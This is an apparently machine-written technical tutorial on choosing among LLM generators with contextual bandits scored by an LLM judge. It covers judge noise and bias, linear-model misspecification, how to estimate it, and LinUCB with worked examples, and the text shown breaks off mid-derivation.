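# Choosing among text generators by an LLM judge's scores: bandit regret when the reward model is wrong

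## What does it mean to choose among generators by a judge's scores?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text in reply to text. LLM routing is the task of deciding which of several such models should answer each prompt. Their prices differ enormously. *ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) tests a router on three models, the cheapest of which costs about 0.003 cents per request and the most expensive about 1.5 cents, roughly 530 times as much. The most expensive model gives better answers on average, but not on every prompt, so the router's task is to learn which prompts each model is worth using for.

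To do that, the router needs a measure of how good the answers were. People can judge this, but slowly. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a call-centre supervisor who can review a few dozen calls a day out of thousands, with illustrative prices of 20 cents for a human review and one cent for an LLM's score. So a second LLM often scores the answers, and the router learns from those scores. A common method is to fit a simple formula that predicts the score from the prompt, and the formula will usually be somewhat wrong. The mathematics of bandit problems, which deals with learners that see only the results of their own choices, can be used to study how much that error worsens the router's choices over a long run of prompts.

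### Generators and the judge

A generator is anything the router can send a prompt to, either a model alone or a model with fixed instructions and settings. One model with two different sets of instructions counts as two generators. The learner is the program that picks among the K generators.

The judge is an LLM that marks answers. *Metric Match* (2026) describes this practice, usually called LLM-as-a-judge, as using LLMs to score or rank what other models write. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) distinguishes between comparing two answers to pick the better one and giving a single answer a number against set criteria. Only the second method matters here, with scores from 0 to 1. In Taberner-Miller's experiments, the judge is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which marks each answer for reasoning, instruction following and communication. The score is the average of these marks, weighted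 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 respectively. The learner treats the judge as a black box, so it can request a score but has no access to how the judge produced it.

LLM judges make systematic errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) lists preferences for long answers regardless of quality, for the answer shown first or last, for the judge's own writing, and for answers with citations, even invented ones. Only the position preference disappears when the judge scores one answer at a time, because it requires at least two answers to compare.

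### Why the choice should depend on the prompt

Trying each generator a few hundred times and keeping the winner works if one generator gives the best answer to every prompt, but it can fail if the best generator depends on the prompt. *PAK-UCB Contextual Bandit* (Hu, Leung and Farnia, 2025) gives an example of this failure. It compares Gemini-2.5-Flash, a Google model, with a rival on two kinds of programming task, counting how often each model's code passes its tests.

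| | Python completion | Java-to-C++ translation | Average, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92.3% | 48.8% | 70.6% |
| Rival | 86.5% | 82.3% | 84.4% |
| Better model for each task | 92.3% | 82.3% | 87.3% |

Choosing a single model by its average sends every prompt to Gemini's rival and loses 5.8 percentage points on Python prompts. The choice also changes with the mix of prompts: Gemini has the better average once Python makes up more than about 85% of them, even though the best model for each task stays the same.

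The ranking of two models can also reverse within one kind of task. Hu and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3-mini solved 70.82% of Sudoku puzzles with more than 15 blank cells, while DeepSeek-Chat solved 50.42%. On easier puzzles, DeepSeek-Chat led by 93.6% to 86.85%. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would score differently.

Pass rates come from running code or checking a solution, whereas Taberner-Miller's figures come from a judge. Over 1,824 test prompts, the best single model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, averaged 0.932, while picking the highest-scoring model for each prompt would have given 0.963. The difference of 0.031 probably overstates what a good router could gain, because picking after the scores are known selects for lucky answers as well as better models.

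### What the learner gets to see

When the learner sends a prompt to generator 2, it gets a score for that generator's answer and no information about how the other generators would have done. This is called bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines learns what a machine pays only by playing it. Each machine is an "arm", as is each generator here. Because the learner has the prompt before it chooses, the problem is a contextual bandit, with the prompt as the context. *Learning to Route LLMs from Bandit Feedback* (2025) applies this framework to routing and traces it to work by Langford and Zhang in 2007.

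The restriction exists because running every model on every prompt would multiply the cost by K, as Taberner-Miller notes. *Reward-Based Online LLM Routing via NeuralUCB* (2026) also assumes that a deployed system calls one model per query.

Bandit feedback forces the learner to explore, which means sending some prompts to generators that do not currently look best. Otherwise, if a generator happened to do badly on its first few prompts, the learner might never try it again and so never correct its low estimate of it. Each prompt used to explore may get a worse answer than it could have had.

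*OrcaRouter* (Bao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough sense of how hard this is in practice. Bao and colleagues routed 8,400 benchmark prompts among ten models and measured a combined score for accuracy and cost, on a scale of 0 to 100. Always using DeepSeek-Chat earned 70.31. Four learners trained on bandit feedback averaged between 69.81 and 70.74, about the same as that constant choice. A similar model that learned from every generator's score on every prompt reached 74.05, but the comparison favors it because it was trained on the test prompts, while the bandit learners were trained on a different collection. Choosing the best model for each prompt in hindsight would have earned 80.72. The quality scores came from a benchmark's grader, though Bao and colleagues list a model-based judge among the possible sources in live use.

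### The protocol, round by round

The K generators and the judge stay fixed throughout, as does the method for turning a prompt into d numbers, called its features. The features usually come from a text embedding, a list of numbers that a small neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Taberner-Miller compresses an embedding to 25 numbers and appends a constant 1, so d = 26. Bao and colleagues keep all 384 numbers of the same embedding and add 40 of their own design, such as measures of length and formatting, so d = 424. We write x for a prompt and φ(x) for its features.

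In each round t, from 1 to T:

1. A prompt x_t arrives, and the learner computes φ(x_t).
2. The learner chooses a generator k_t, using φ(x_t) and its record of earlier rounds.
3. Generator k_t writes an answer.
4. The judge reads the prompt and the answer and returns a score s_t between 0 and 1.
5. The learner adds φ(x_t), k_t and s_t to its record.

Hu and colleagues describe nearly the same loop. They draw prompts independently from one fixed distribution, which the list above does not require, and they score answers with a fixed function, so the same answer always gets the same score. An LLM judge can give the same answer 0.8 one time and 0.7 another. The generator also varies and may write a good answer once and a poor one the next time.

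Averaging over both kinds of chance gives the expected judge score, f_k(x). This is the mean score that generator k would get on prompt x if it answered the prompt over and over and the judge marked every answer. A single score is then

s_t = f_{k_t}(x_t) + noise,

where the noise averages to zero over repeated answers and repeated judgements.

### Regret

A policy is a rule that maps each prompt to a generator. The best policy, in the sense of *Towards Costless Model Selection in Contextual Bandits* (2021), picks for every context the arm with the highest expected reward. Here that means sending x to the generator with the largest f_k(x). The learner cannot simply follow this policy, because it does not know the f_k. Judge regret measures how far it falls short:

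judge regret = Σ_t [ max_k f_k(x_t) − f_{k_t}(x_t) ], summed over t = 1, …, T.

Suppose that on some prompt four generators have expected scores of 0.82, 0.79, 0.70 and 0.65, and the learner picks the second. Its regret grows by 0.03, even if the judge gives that particular answer 0.95, because regret compares expected scores rather than the scores of individual answers. The learner cannot calculate its own regret, since the sum includes the expected scores of generators it did not choose, so regret is used by the person analysing the learner.

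Regret is also a demanding measure because it compares the learner with the best generator for each prompt. A learner that always chose the best single generator could still have large regret. If Taberner-Miller's difference of 0.031 held over a million prompts, always choosing Gemini-2.5-Pro would lose up to 31,000 points of judge score.

The most important property of regret is how it grows with T. If it grows more slowly than T, the average loss per prompt shrinks towards zero, but if it grows in proportion to T, the learner's choices stay worse than the best policy's by the same average amount, however much data it collects. For example, a learner whose regret is 0.01 × T and one whose regret is 10 × √T have each lost 10,000 after a million rounds. After four million rounds, the first has lost 40,000 and the second 20,000. The first is still losing 0.01 per prompt, while the second is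 losing only about 0.0025, and that figure keeps falling.

### Three quantities and two gaps

The expected judge score is a proxy for verified quality, q_k(x), which is the average value of generator k's answers to prompt x by the standard that matters, such as expert review. The learner fits a linear formula to approximate the expected judge score, and the formula's output is the linear prediction.

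A linear model predicts generator k's score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding up the results. This is written φ(x)·θ_k, where θ_k is the list of d weights for generator k. Each generator needs its own weights because all of them receive the same prompt and therefore have the same features. With shared weights, the formula would predict the same score for every generator. Poon, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Online Multi-LLM Selection via Contextual Bandits under Unstructured Context Evolution*, keep a separate linear model for each LLM, as do Bao and colleagues and Taberner-Miller.

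A judge's scores may not be linear in the features. Suppose each prompt has three features: a constant 1, a 1 or 0 for whether it asks for code, and a 1 or 0 for whether it is in French. One generator has an expected score of 0.80 on every kind of prompt except French requests for code, where it gets 0.72. A linear formula can lower its prediction for code and for French, but it cannot lower it only for prompts with both properties. The linear formula with the smallest maximum error predicts 0.82 for prompts with neither property, 0.78 for prompts with one and 0.74 for prompts with both, so every prediction is off by 0.02.

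That 0.02 is the misspecification, ε. In general, ε is the largest distance between f_k(x) and φ(x)·θ_k over all prompts and generators, when the weights θ_k are chosen to make that largest distance as small as possible. *Misspecified Linear Bandits* (2017) studied such deviations from linearity before LLM routing existed. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (2026) writes each reward as the sum of a linear part, an unknown term between −ε and ε, and noise. Other definitions use an average error instead of the largest one. *Towards Costless Model Selection*, for example, uses the average squared error. An average can be much smaller than the maximum if prompts with large errors are rare.

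More data does not shrink ε. When the learner has few scores, poorly estimated weights add to its prediction error, but that part fades as scores accumulate. As Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, a model class that is too simple can leave an error even with unlimited data and no noise.

Realizability is the assumption that ε = 0, meaning that the learner's class of models contains the true expected score. Much of the routing theory relies on it. Hu and colleagues assume it for a richer class than the linear one. Poon and colleagues assume it for linear models, a choice they make "for analytical simplicity", even though their feedback is a user's yes or no.

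The second gap is judge bias, b_k(x) = f_k(x) − q_k(x), which is positive when the judge overrates a generator's answers and negative when the judge underrates them. Ao and colleagues build their model around this term and let it vary with the generator and the prompt. Replacing f_k with q_k in the regret formula gives quality regret, which is presumably what the owner of a service cares about.

Either gap can be present without the other. Suppose a judge adds 0.10 to every answer from one generator, perhaps because it comes from the same family of models, and that verified quality is linear in the features. The weight on the constant feature absorbs the 0.10, so ε is zero even though the judge is biased. In the French example, suppose experts rate the generator 0.80 on every kind of prompt. Then quality is linear, and the misspecification comes entirely from the judge's bias of −0.08 on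 French requests for code. If the experts instead rated the generator 0.72 on those prompts, the judge would have no bias there, but ε would still be 0.02.

The literature uses "misspecification" for both gaps. Hong and colleagues define "misspecification for the bandit reward" as the distance between the true reward and the nearest function in the learner's class. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), a misspecified reward is a proxy that differs from the true objective, for instance by weighting commuting time wrongly against carbon emissions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) also uses "reward misspecification" for the proxy reward minus the true one, which has the form of judge bias. Sridhar, Mahdavi and colleagues, in *Correlation-Aware Contextual Bandits with Surrogate Rewards for LLM Routing* (2026), assume realizability for the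 true rewards and use "surrogate misspecification" for a surrogate reward's departure from them. A reader could easily mistake a guarantee about one gap for a guarantee about the other. From here on, misspecification means only the linear model's error about the judge's expected scores, and judge bias means only the judge's error about quality.

### A running example

For example, a learner might have to route T = 1,000,000 prompts among K = 4 generators, using d = 64 features and scores from 0 to 1, with a misspecification of ε = 0.02. It must estimate 4 × 64 = 256 weights. This scale is realistic, since Taberner-Miller's router starts with three models, later adds a fourth, and uses 26 features and judge scores on the same range. The value of ε is assumed, and was chosen to give round numbers.

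An error of 0.02 matters more when the generators' expected scores are close. In Taberner-Miller's test, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.932, Mistral-Large 0.923 and Llama-3.1-8B 0.793. An error of 0.02 would hardly ever affect a choice between two generators whose expected scores differ by 0.13. But the top two averages differ by only 0.009, less than half of ε, and when the difference on a prompt is that small, even the best linear formula can rank the wrong generator first.

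## How much of a judge's score is noise, and how much is structure a linear model misses?

A judge's score can differ from the linear model's prediction because the model is wrong about the generator's average score on that kind of prompt, or because this particular score is unusually high or low.

Every observed score is a sum of three parts:

s_t = φ(x_t)·θ_{k_t} + m_{k_t}(x_t) + η_t.

Here φ(x_t)·θ_{k_t} is the linear prediction, m_k(x) = f_k(x) − φ(x)·θ_k is the model's error in predicting the expected score, and η_t is the noise. With the weights that define ε, this error always lies between −ε and ε.

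For the French requests for code, the linear formula predicted 0.74 and the expected score was 0.72. If one answer scores 0.80, that score is the sum of the prediction of 0.74, the linear model's error of −0.02, and noise of 0.08. The −0.02 recurs whenever that generator gets such a prompt, but the noise varies and might be −0.05 next time. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, averaging 100 scores reduces that to about 0.01 but doesn't change the −0.02. The sum has no separate term for judge bias because the expected score, f_k(x), already includes any error the judge makes consistently.

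### Two sources of noise

Both the generator and the judge contribute to the noise. If the judge marks each answer independently, their contributions add up:

noise variance = variance between answers + average variance of the judge's marks for one answer.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured only the noise that comes from the judge. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, scored fixed answers to 29 questions 50 times each, on a scale of 1 to 10. Repeated scores of the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.60 points, or 0.067 on a scale of 0 to 1. This noise made up 44.7% of the total variance in the scores. The share is probably high because Yagubyan deliberately chose good answers, averaging 9.3 and 9.4, so they differed little in quality.

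In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) varied the answers as well. Five models each answered 80 two-part questions ten times, and the same five models scored every answer from 1 to 10. The table gives the variance of each model's scores, in squared points.

| Source of variance | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 1.530 | 0.882 | 0.634 | 0.408 | 0.393 |
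| Answer to the same question | 0.266 | 0.238 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Judge's overall leniency | 0.947 | 0.503 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.427 |
| Residual | 1.486 | 1.130 | 0.564 | 0.661 | 0.830 |

A learner's features are meant to explain the variance between questions. The residual contains the judges' randomness, but also any tendency of a judge to be harsh on particular questions, which is not noise because it would recur. Adding the residual to the variance between answers therefore gives a rough upper estimate of the noise. For scores on a scale of 0 to 1, that estimate runs from about 0.008 for GPT-5.2 to 0.022 for Qwen. The running example will use a noise variance of 0.01, a standard deviation of 0.1.

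Zhu and colleagues take the low variance between answers for Gemini and Claude as a sign that stronger models write more consistent answers. The scoring may also have hidden some variation. With Gemini as the judge, the three strongest models averaged between 9.62 and 9.88 out of 10, which left little room for one answer to score higher than another.

### Errors that repetition does not remove

When one judge scores each of the 80 questions once, averaging divides the other variances by 80 but leaves the judge's leniency unchanged. Zhu and colleagues found that leniency then made up more than 94% of the variance in a model's average score. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows a similar pattern on a scale of 0 to 1. Running one judge ten times gave standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054 for a single sample, while three different judges differed by 0.100 to 0.221.

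When a learner uses one judge, the weight on the constant feature absorbs any fixed leniency, such as the 0.10 that the judge adds in the earlier example. Leniency adds to ε only if it varies with the prompt in a way the linear formula cannot fit.

Making the judge less random may increase ε. An LLM's temperature controls how randomly it chooses words. When Yagubyan lowered it from 1 to 0 in a test where judges compared pairs of answers, the share of verdicts that differed from the judge's own majority verdict fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But suppose a judge at temperature 1 gives an answer 0.7 half the time and 0.8 half the time, for an average of 0.75. At temperature 0 it might give 0.8 every time. The extra 0.05 is then part of the expected score, and a linear formula is unlikely to predict which prompts this happens on.

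A judge's scores also depend on its instructions. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which tests judges on AI agents' use of software tools, changing the temperature moved one judge's overall alignment by at most 0.6 percentage points. That alignment is averaged over 3,771 records, so single scores could have varied much more. Changing the format of the instructions moved results by more than 5 points for one pairing of judge and generator. For the learner, the instructions are part of the judge, so rewording them changes f_k.

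### When to ask the judge again

An LLM judge can give the same answer different scores, so people often have it score each answer several times. In *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026) studied how to divide a fixed number of queries among many answers to minimize the largest error in any answer's average score. They model the score of a fixed answer as a mean plus noise, which covers only the judge's randomness.

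If the variances are known, their method always gives the next query to the answer with the largest variance divided by queries so far. Each answer ends up with queries in proportion to its variance. For example, two answers with variances of 0.04 and 0.01 would get 80 and 20 of 100 queries, and both averages would have a standard error of 0.022. An equal split would leave the noisier one at 0.028. For N answers and B queries, the worst error is at most

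√(2V log(2N/δ) / B)

with probability 1 − δ, where V is the sum of the variances. The same argument for an equal split replaces V with N times the largest variance, so the method helps most when a few answers are much noisier than the rest. When the variances are unknown, a second version first marks every answer equally often and then works from deliberately high estimates of the variances.

Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 prompt–answer pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset. Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano rated each pair 30 times on each of four qualities, and the simulation drew from those ratings. For GPT-4.1 nano's ratings of helpfulness, the version with unknown variances had a worst error of 0.265 points after 50,000 queries, while an equal split had 0.291 after 100,000. Saha and colleagues conclude that their method needs about half as many queries as an equal split. Their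 results support this in four of the eight combinations of judge and quality. In the other four, the method at 50,000 queries was 0.02 to 0.06 points worse than the equal split at 100,000. They also tuned a setting on these experiments, and a poor choice removed most of the benefit.

*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the problem to several judges with different prices. The best plan sends all the queries about an answer to the judge with the lowest product of price and variance. This assumes that all judges have the same average score for that answer, which Lee and colleagues call an idealisation. The assumption is strong, given the differences in leniency described above. For example, the rule would choose a judge that gave every answer 0.8, because its scores would have no variance.

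A router gains less from repeated marking. Suppose the noise variance of 0.0100 consists of 0.0040 from the answers and 0.0060 from the judge. Marking each answer four times reduces the total to 0.0055, and further marking can't reduce it below 0.0040. Repeated marking doesn't change the linear model's error. Zhu and colleagues show that new questions improve a benchmark average more than repeated answers to old ones, and a learner with a steady supply of prompts is in a similar position. Repetition is more useful to it for measuring the noise.

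### What bandit proofs assume about the noise

Proofs about bandits usually assume that the noise has mean zero given the past and is sub-Gaussian, meaning that large deviations are at least as rare as under a bell curve of some width σ. Formally,

E[exp(λη_t) | past] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2) for every number λ,

where the past includes all earlier prompts, choices and scores, together with the current prompt and choice. If n scores of this kind share the same mean, their average misses it by u or more with probability at most 2 exp(−nu²/(2σ²)).

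Scores on a bounded scale always meet the sub-Gaussian condition. As Saha and colleagues note, any score between a and b satisfies it with σ² = (b − a)²/4, so scores from 0 to 1 have σ = 0.5 at most. This value is often higher than necessary. To keep the chance of an error of 0.05 or more below about 1.4%, the bound requires 1,000 scores with σ = 0.5 and 40 with σ = 0.1.

The noise can fail to have mean zero given the past if the judge changes. Suppose that generator A has an expected score of 0.85 and generator B has 0.82, and a new version of the judge marks everything 0.05 lower. The learner has mostly been using A, so its estimate for A gradually falls to 0.80, while its estimate for B rests on old scores and stays at 0.82. It switches to B, although A is still better, and keeps favoring B until enough new scores bring B's estimate below A's. A change of 0.05 is plausible, since two judges'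 average marks for faithfulness in *MÖVE* differed by 0.075.

The assumption also fails if a score depends on earlier ones. A judge that marks many answers in one long conversation may be harsher on a decent answer after several excellent ones, in which case the noise depends on the learner's earlier choices. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos et al., 2025) cites evidence of a related effect, in which the order of the attributes in a judge's instructions shifts its scores. Starting a new conversation for every answer and using the same version of the judge throughout mostly avoids both problems.

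### Ceilings, coarse scales and near-binary scores

A linear model cannot exactly fit scores that level off at the top of the judge's scale. Suppose a generator's expected score would be 0.7 + 0.6z without a cap at 1, where z runs from 0 for the hardest prompts to 1 for the easiest. With the cap, the score rises until z = 0.5 and is flat from there. The straight line with the smallest maximum error is 0.775 + 0.3z. It is 0.075 too high at both ends and 0.075 too low in the middle, and it predicts an impossible 1.075 for the easiest prompts. The cap alone therefore gives ε = 0.075, almost four times the value in the running example.

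Some judges often give scores at or near the maximum. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) compares judges that score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two Qwen3 models gave scores heavily concentrated near 10, while two GPT-OSS models used most of the scale.

Judges also use far fewer values than their scales allow. Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, had three judges score 15,406 answers in several formats. On a scale of 0 to 100, the judges used 33 to 37 different values, and 75% to almost 100% of their scores were multiples of five. They used those values so unevenly that the scale effectively had about 7 to 12 levels, compared with 3 or 4 for a scale of 1 to 5.

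If a judge rounds to steps of size h, its score can jump by h between two very similar prompts. A formula that gives similar prompts similar predictions must then be wrong by about h/2 on at least one of them. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, this error is 0.025 for multiples of five on a scale of 0 to 100, 0.125 for a scale of 1 to 5, and 0.5 for accept or reject. But randomness in the judge's scores can smooth the jumps. If a borderline prompt gets 0.75 half the time and 0.80 half the time, its expected score is 0.775. So a coarse scale mainly adds noise if the scores are quite random, and misspecification otherwise.

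*TrustJudge* (2025) proposes replacing the judge's most likely score with the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. A judge that assigns 55% probability to a 4 and 45% to a 5 then gives 4.45 instead of 4. These probabilities may not be available from a black-box judge, but averaging repeated scores approximates the same number.

The choice of scale can also involve a trade-off between the two gaps. Across six benchmarks, *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges agreed best with people on a scale of 0 to 5 and worst on 0 to 10. Better agreement with people reduces judge bias, but after conversion to 0–1, whole-number marks from 0 to 5 have steps twice as large as those from 0 to 10. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* found that the same judgement can convert to a different number depending on the scale, so switching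 scales during a run creates another problem.

*No One Size Fits All* (Cho, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes QueryBandits, a bandit that chooses among five ways of rewriting a question before GPT-4o answers it. It uses 17 yes-or-no features of the question and a separate linear model for each rewriting method. When the reward came from the LLM judge alone, it was "nearly binary", and Cho and colleagues report that this hurt the bandit's balance between exploring and using what it had learned. They settled on a reward that gave 60% of the weight to the judge's label and a combined 40% to two measures of textual similarity to a reference answer.

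This is weaker evidence about judges than it may seem, because Cho and colleagues asked their judge for a label of 0 or 1. Their remedy also needs a reference answer, which a router rarely has for a live prompt. The mixed reward differs from the judge's score, so a learner that does well on one may not do well on the other.

A linear model can match the expected value of a binary score exactly, because that value is the probability of a 1, which can be linear in the features. Suppose the probability is linear and varies evenly between 0.7 and 0.9 across prompts. The model then has ε = 0 but explains only about 2% of the variance in the scores, because each score is still a 0 or a 1. The noise variance is about 0.16, or 16 times that of the running example. If the probability instead rises from about 0.05 to 0.95 along an S-shaped logistic curve, the best straight line misses it by up to 0.06.

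A judge with a small ε is not necessarily useful. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compares judges with workers' own ratings and reports that a Llama model gave nearly constant scores. A linear formula fits a constant score perfectly, but the learner can't use that score to choose between generators.

### Judges that compare two answers

When a judge picks the better of two answers, the learner has to call two generators for each prompt, and it gets a win, a loss or a tie instead of a score for each answer. The result depends on the difference between the generators, usually through an S-shaped curve, so a linear model of scores no longer applies directly. The verdict can also make a small difference look decisive. Yagubyan's judges regularly picked winners between answers whose average scores differed by only 0.19 to 0.36 points out of 10.

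Judges comparing two answers also prefer one position over the other. On a scale from −2 to +2, Gondara and colleagues measured a bias of 0.33 towards the second answer for two judges and 0.89 towards the first for another. Repeating a comparison in the same order does not remove this bias, but choosing the order at random makes it more like noise, which averages out.

### Estimating the misspecification

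A linear model's fit is a poor guide to ε, because noise also worsens the fit. Sprejer and colleagues predicted simulated human ratings from the scores of ten judges. Their flexible additive model explained 57.5% of the variance when each rating came from one of 14 simulated people chosen at random, and 69.5% when the target was the average of all 14. Both cases used the same kind of model, but the averaged target was less noisy.

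Comparing a linear model with a more flexible one is not conclusive either. In the test with individual ratings, a small neural network explained 57.8% and the best linear baseline 54.4%. But the baseline used the average of the ten judges' marks, while the network could weigh each judge separately, so the gap does not measure the effect of curved relationships alone.

Repeated answers give a more direct estimate:

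1. Draw prompts at random from the service's traffic and send each to a randomly chosen generator. The learner's own record will not do, because it contains each generator mostly on prompts where the learner expected it to do well.
2. Fit the weights on most of the data and hold back the rest.
3. For each held-out prompt, get two separate answers from its generator and have the judge mark each in a new conversation. Call the scores s and s′.
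4. Average the squared differences between the scores and the linear predictions. This is the residual variance.
5. Average (s − s′)²/2 over the prompts. This is the noise variance, since subtracting one score from the other cancels the expected score and leaves only noise. Lee and colleagues use the same formula for repeated marks.
6. Subtract the noise variance from the residual variance and take the square root.

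If the residual variance is 0.0104 and the noise variance is 0.0100, the difference is 0.0004 and ε = 0.02.

Step 3 requires two newly generated answers. If the judge scores one answer twice, the procedure measures only the judge's share of the noise, 0.0060. The difference becomes 0.0044 and the estimate 0.066, which is more than three times too large. A service that caches replies to repeated prompts causes the same error.

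The estimate also needs a lot of data, because it is a small difference between two larger numbers. With noise of this size, the estimate of 0.0004 has a standard error of about 0.0003 on 1,000 held-out prompts, and reducing that to 0.0001 takes about 11,000 prompts. Error in the fitted weights adds roughly d × noise variance / n, where n is the number of training scores per generator. With d = 64, this is another 0.0004 at n = 1,600, which would double the result, and 0.00004 at n = 16,000.

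Even a precise estimate of the average error does not bound the largest error. An error of 0.02 on every prompt gives an average squared error of 0.0004, but so does an error of 0.2 on 1% of prompts and none on the rest. Suppose that French requests for code make up 1% of the traffic and the other three kinds of prompt make up 33% each. A linear formula fitted to minimize the average squared error gives little weight to the rare kind. Its average misspecification is about 0.008, but its error on French requests for code is 0.073, although another linear formula could have kept every error to 0.02. A sample of 11,000 prompts would probably not include a kind that appears once in 100,000, and the error on that kind could be any size.

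## How does a learner choose when the linear model is right?

Suppose for now that ε = 0, so each generator k has a list of weights θ_k that predicts its expected judge score exactly on every prompt. The learner still has to estimate those weights from noisy scores, and it sees scores only for the generators it chooses. The standard method is LinUCB (linear upper confidence bound). *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) introduced it for choosing stories on Yahoo's front page. On a dataset of over 33 million events, it got 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that ignored the context.

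### The algorithm

For each generator, LinUCB keeps a d × d matrix V_k and a list b_k of d numbers. V_k starts as the identity matrix I, and b_k starts at zero. Whenever generator k answers a prompt x and gets a score s, the learner adds φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ, the matrix of products of every pair of features, to V_k, and adds s·φ(x) to b_k. V_k therefore depends on which prompts generator k has answered but not on the scores it received.

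The estimated weights are

θ̂_k = V_k⁻¹ b_k.

This method, ridge regression, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors plus the sum of squared weights. The second sum pulls the weights towards zero, which ensures a unique solution even when a generator has answered fewer than d prompts. Its effect shrinks as scores accumulate.

The learner also needs to know how far to trust each prediction, which depends on

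u_k(x) = √( φ(x)ᵀ V_k⁻¹ φ(x) ).

This number is small if generator k has answered many prompts with similar features. If the only feature is a constant 1, it equals 1/√(n + 1) after n prompts, so it shrinks at roughly the same rate as the error of an average. The confidence width is w_k(x) = β·u_k(x). β should be large enough that the expected score almost certainly lies within one width of the prediction.

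In each round, the learner does the following:

1. It computes the upper bound φ(x)·θ̂_k + w_k(x) for every generator.
2. It sends the prompt to the generator with the highest upper bound.
3. It updates V_k and b_k for that generator only.

A generator can have the highest upper bound because its predicted score is high or because the learner has little evidence about it on similar prompts. The learner therefore explores without setting aside rounds for random trials.

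### One round by hand

Suppose a learner chooses between two generators, A and B, and each prompt has two features. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 if the prompt asks for code and 0 otherwise. A plain prompt therefore has features (1, 0), and a code prompt has (1, 1). A has answered four code prompts, with scores totaling 3.6, and B has answered four plain prompts, with scores totaling 3.5. Now a code prompt arrives, and the learner uses β = 0.2.

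| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| V_k | rows (5, 4) and (4, 5) | rows (5, 0) and (0, 1) |
| b_k | (3.6, 3.6) | (3.5, 0) |
| Estimated weights | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.7, 0) |
| Predicted score on code | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| u_k on code | 0.471 | 1.095 |
| Width | 0.094 | 0.219 |
| Upper bound | 0.894 | 0.919 |

B gets the prompt, although A has the higher predicted score. Suppose the judge gives B's answer 0.6. V_B then has rows (6, 1) and (1, 2), and b_B is (4.1, 0.6). B's predicted score on code falls to 0.65 and u_B falls to 0.74, so B's upper bound is now 0.79. A's upper bound is still 0.894, so the next code prompt goes to A.

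This β is too small, however. From A's four scores, the learner can estimate only the sum of A's two weights. Ridge regression splits that sum evenly, so A's predicted score on a plain prompt is 0.40 and its upper bound is 0.55. B's upper bound there is 0.78, so the learner chooses B. If A's true expected score on plain prompts is 0.95, the learner will never find out. More code prompts don't help, because A's upper bound on plain prompts stays below 0.6 if its scores on code prompts keep averaging 0.9. B's predicted score on plain prompts approaches its average of 0.875, and the learner loses an average of 0.075 on every plain prompt for as long as it runs.

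### How wide the interval must be

Choosing β is difficult because the learner's choices depend on earlier scores, so the data are not a random sample. An estimate that starts too high soon gets corrected, but one that starts too low may not be. Li and colleagues used β = 1 + √(ln(2/δ)/2) for a failure probability of δ, which is valid if the scores are independent given the features. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, in *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (2011), point out that Li and colleagues, among others, overlooked this dependence, and prove a bound that allows for it.

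The error in the estimated weights has two parts:

θ̂_k − θ_k = V_k⁻¹N_k − V_k⁻¹θ_k, where N_k = Σ_t η_t φ(x_t),

and the sum runs over the rounds in which the learner chose generator k. The term with N_k comes from the noise, and the other comes from the pull towards zero. If the noise is sub-Gaussian with width σ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, in every round at once,

N_kᵀ V_k⁻¹ N_k ≤ 2σ² log( √det(V_k) / δ ).

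Here det(V_k), the determinant of V_k, is a number that grows as the generator answers more prompts. The bound is called self-normalised because it scales N_k by V_k, which comes from the same prompts as N_k.

The proof starts with a fixed list of numbers v and the quantity exp( v·N_k/σ − ½ Σ_t (v·φ(x_t))² ). Each round multiplies this quantity by a factor whose mean, given the past, is at most 1. That follows from the sub-Gaussian condition and holds for any rule the learner uses to choose generators. Averaging over v, drawn from a bell curve in d dimensions, gives

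exp( N_kᵀV_k⁻¹N_k / (2σ²) ) / √det(V_k),

whose mean is also at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and has a mean of at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ, which rearranges to the inequality above. To cover every round at once, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues apply the same argument at the first round in which the inequality fails.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then bounds the error of any prediction by u_k(x) times

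β_k = σ √( 2 log( K√det(V_k) / δ ) ) + S,

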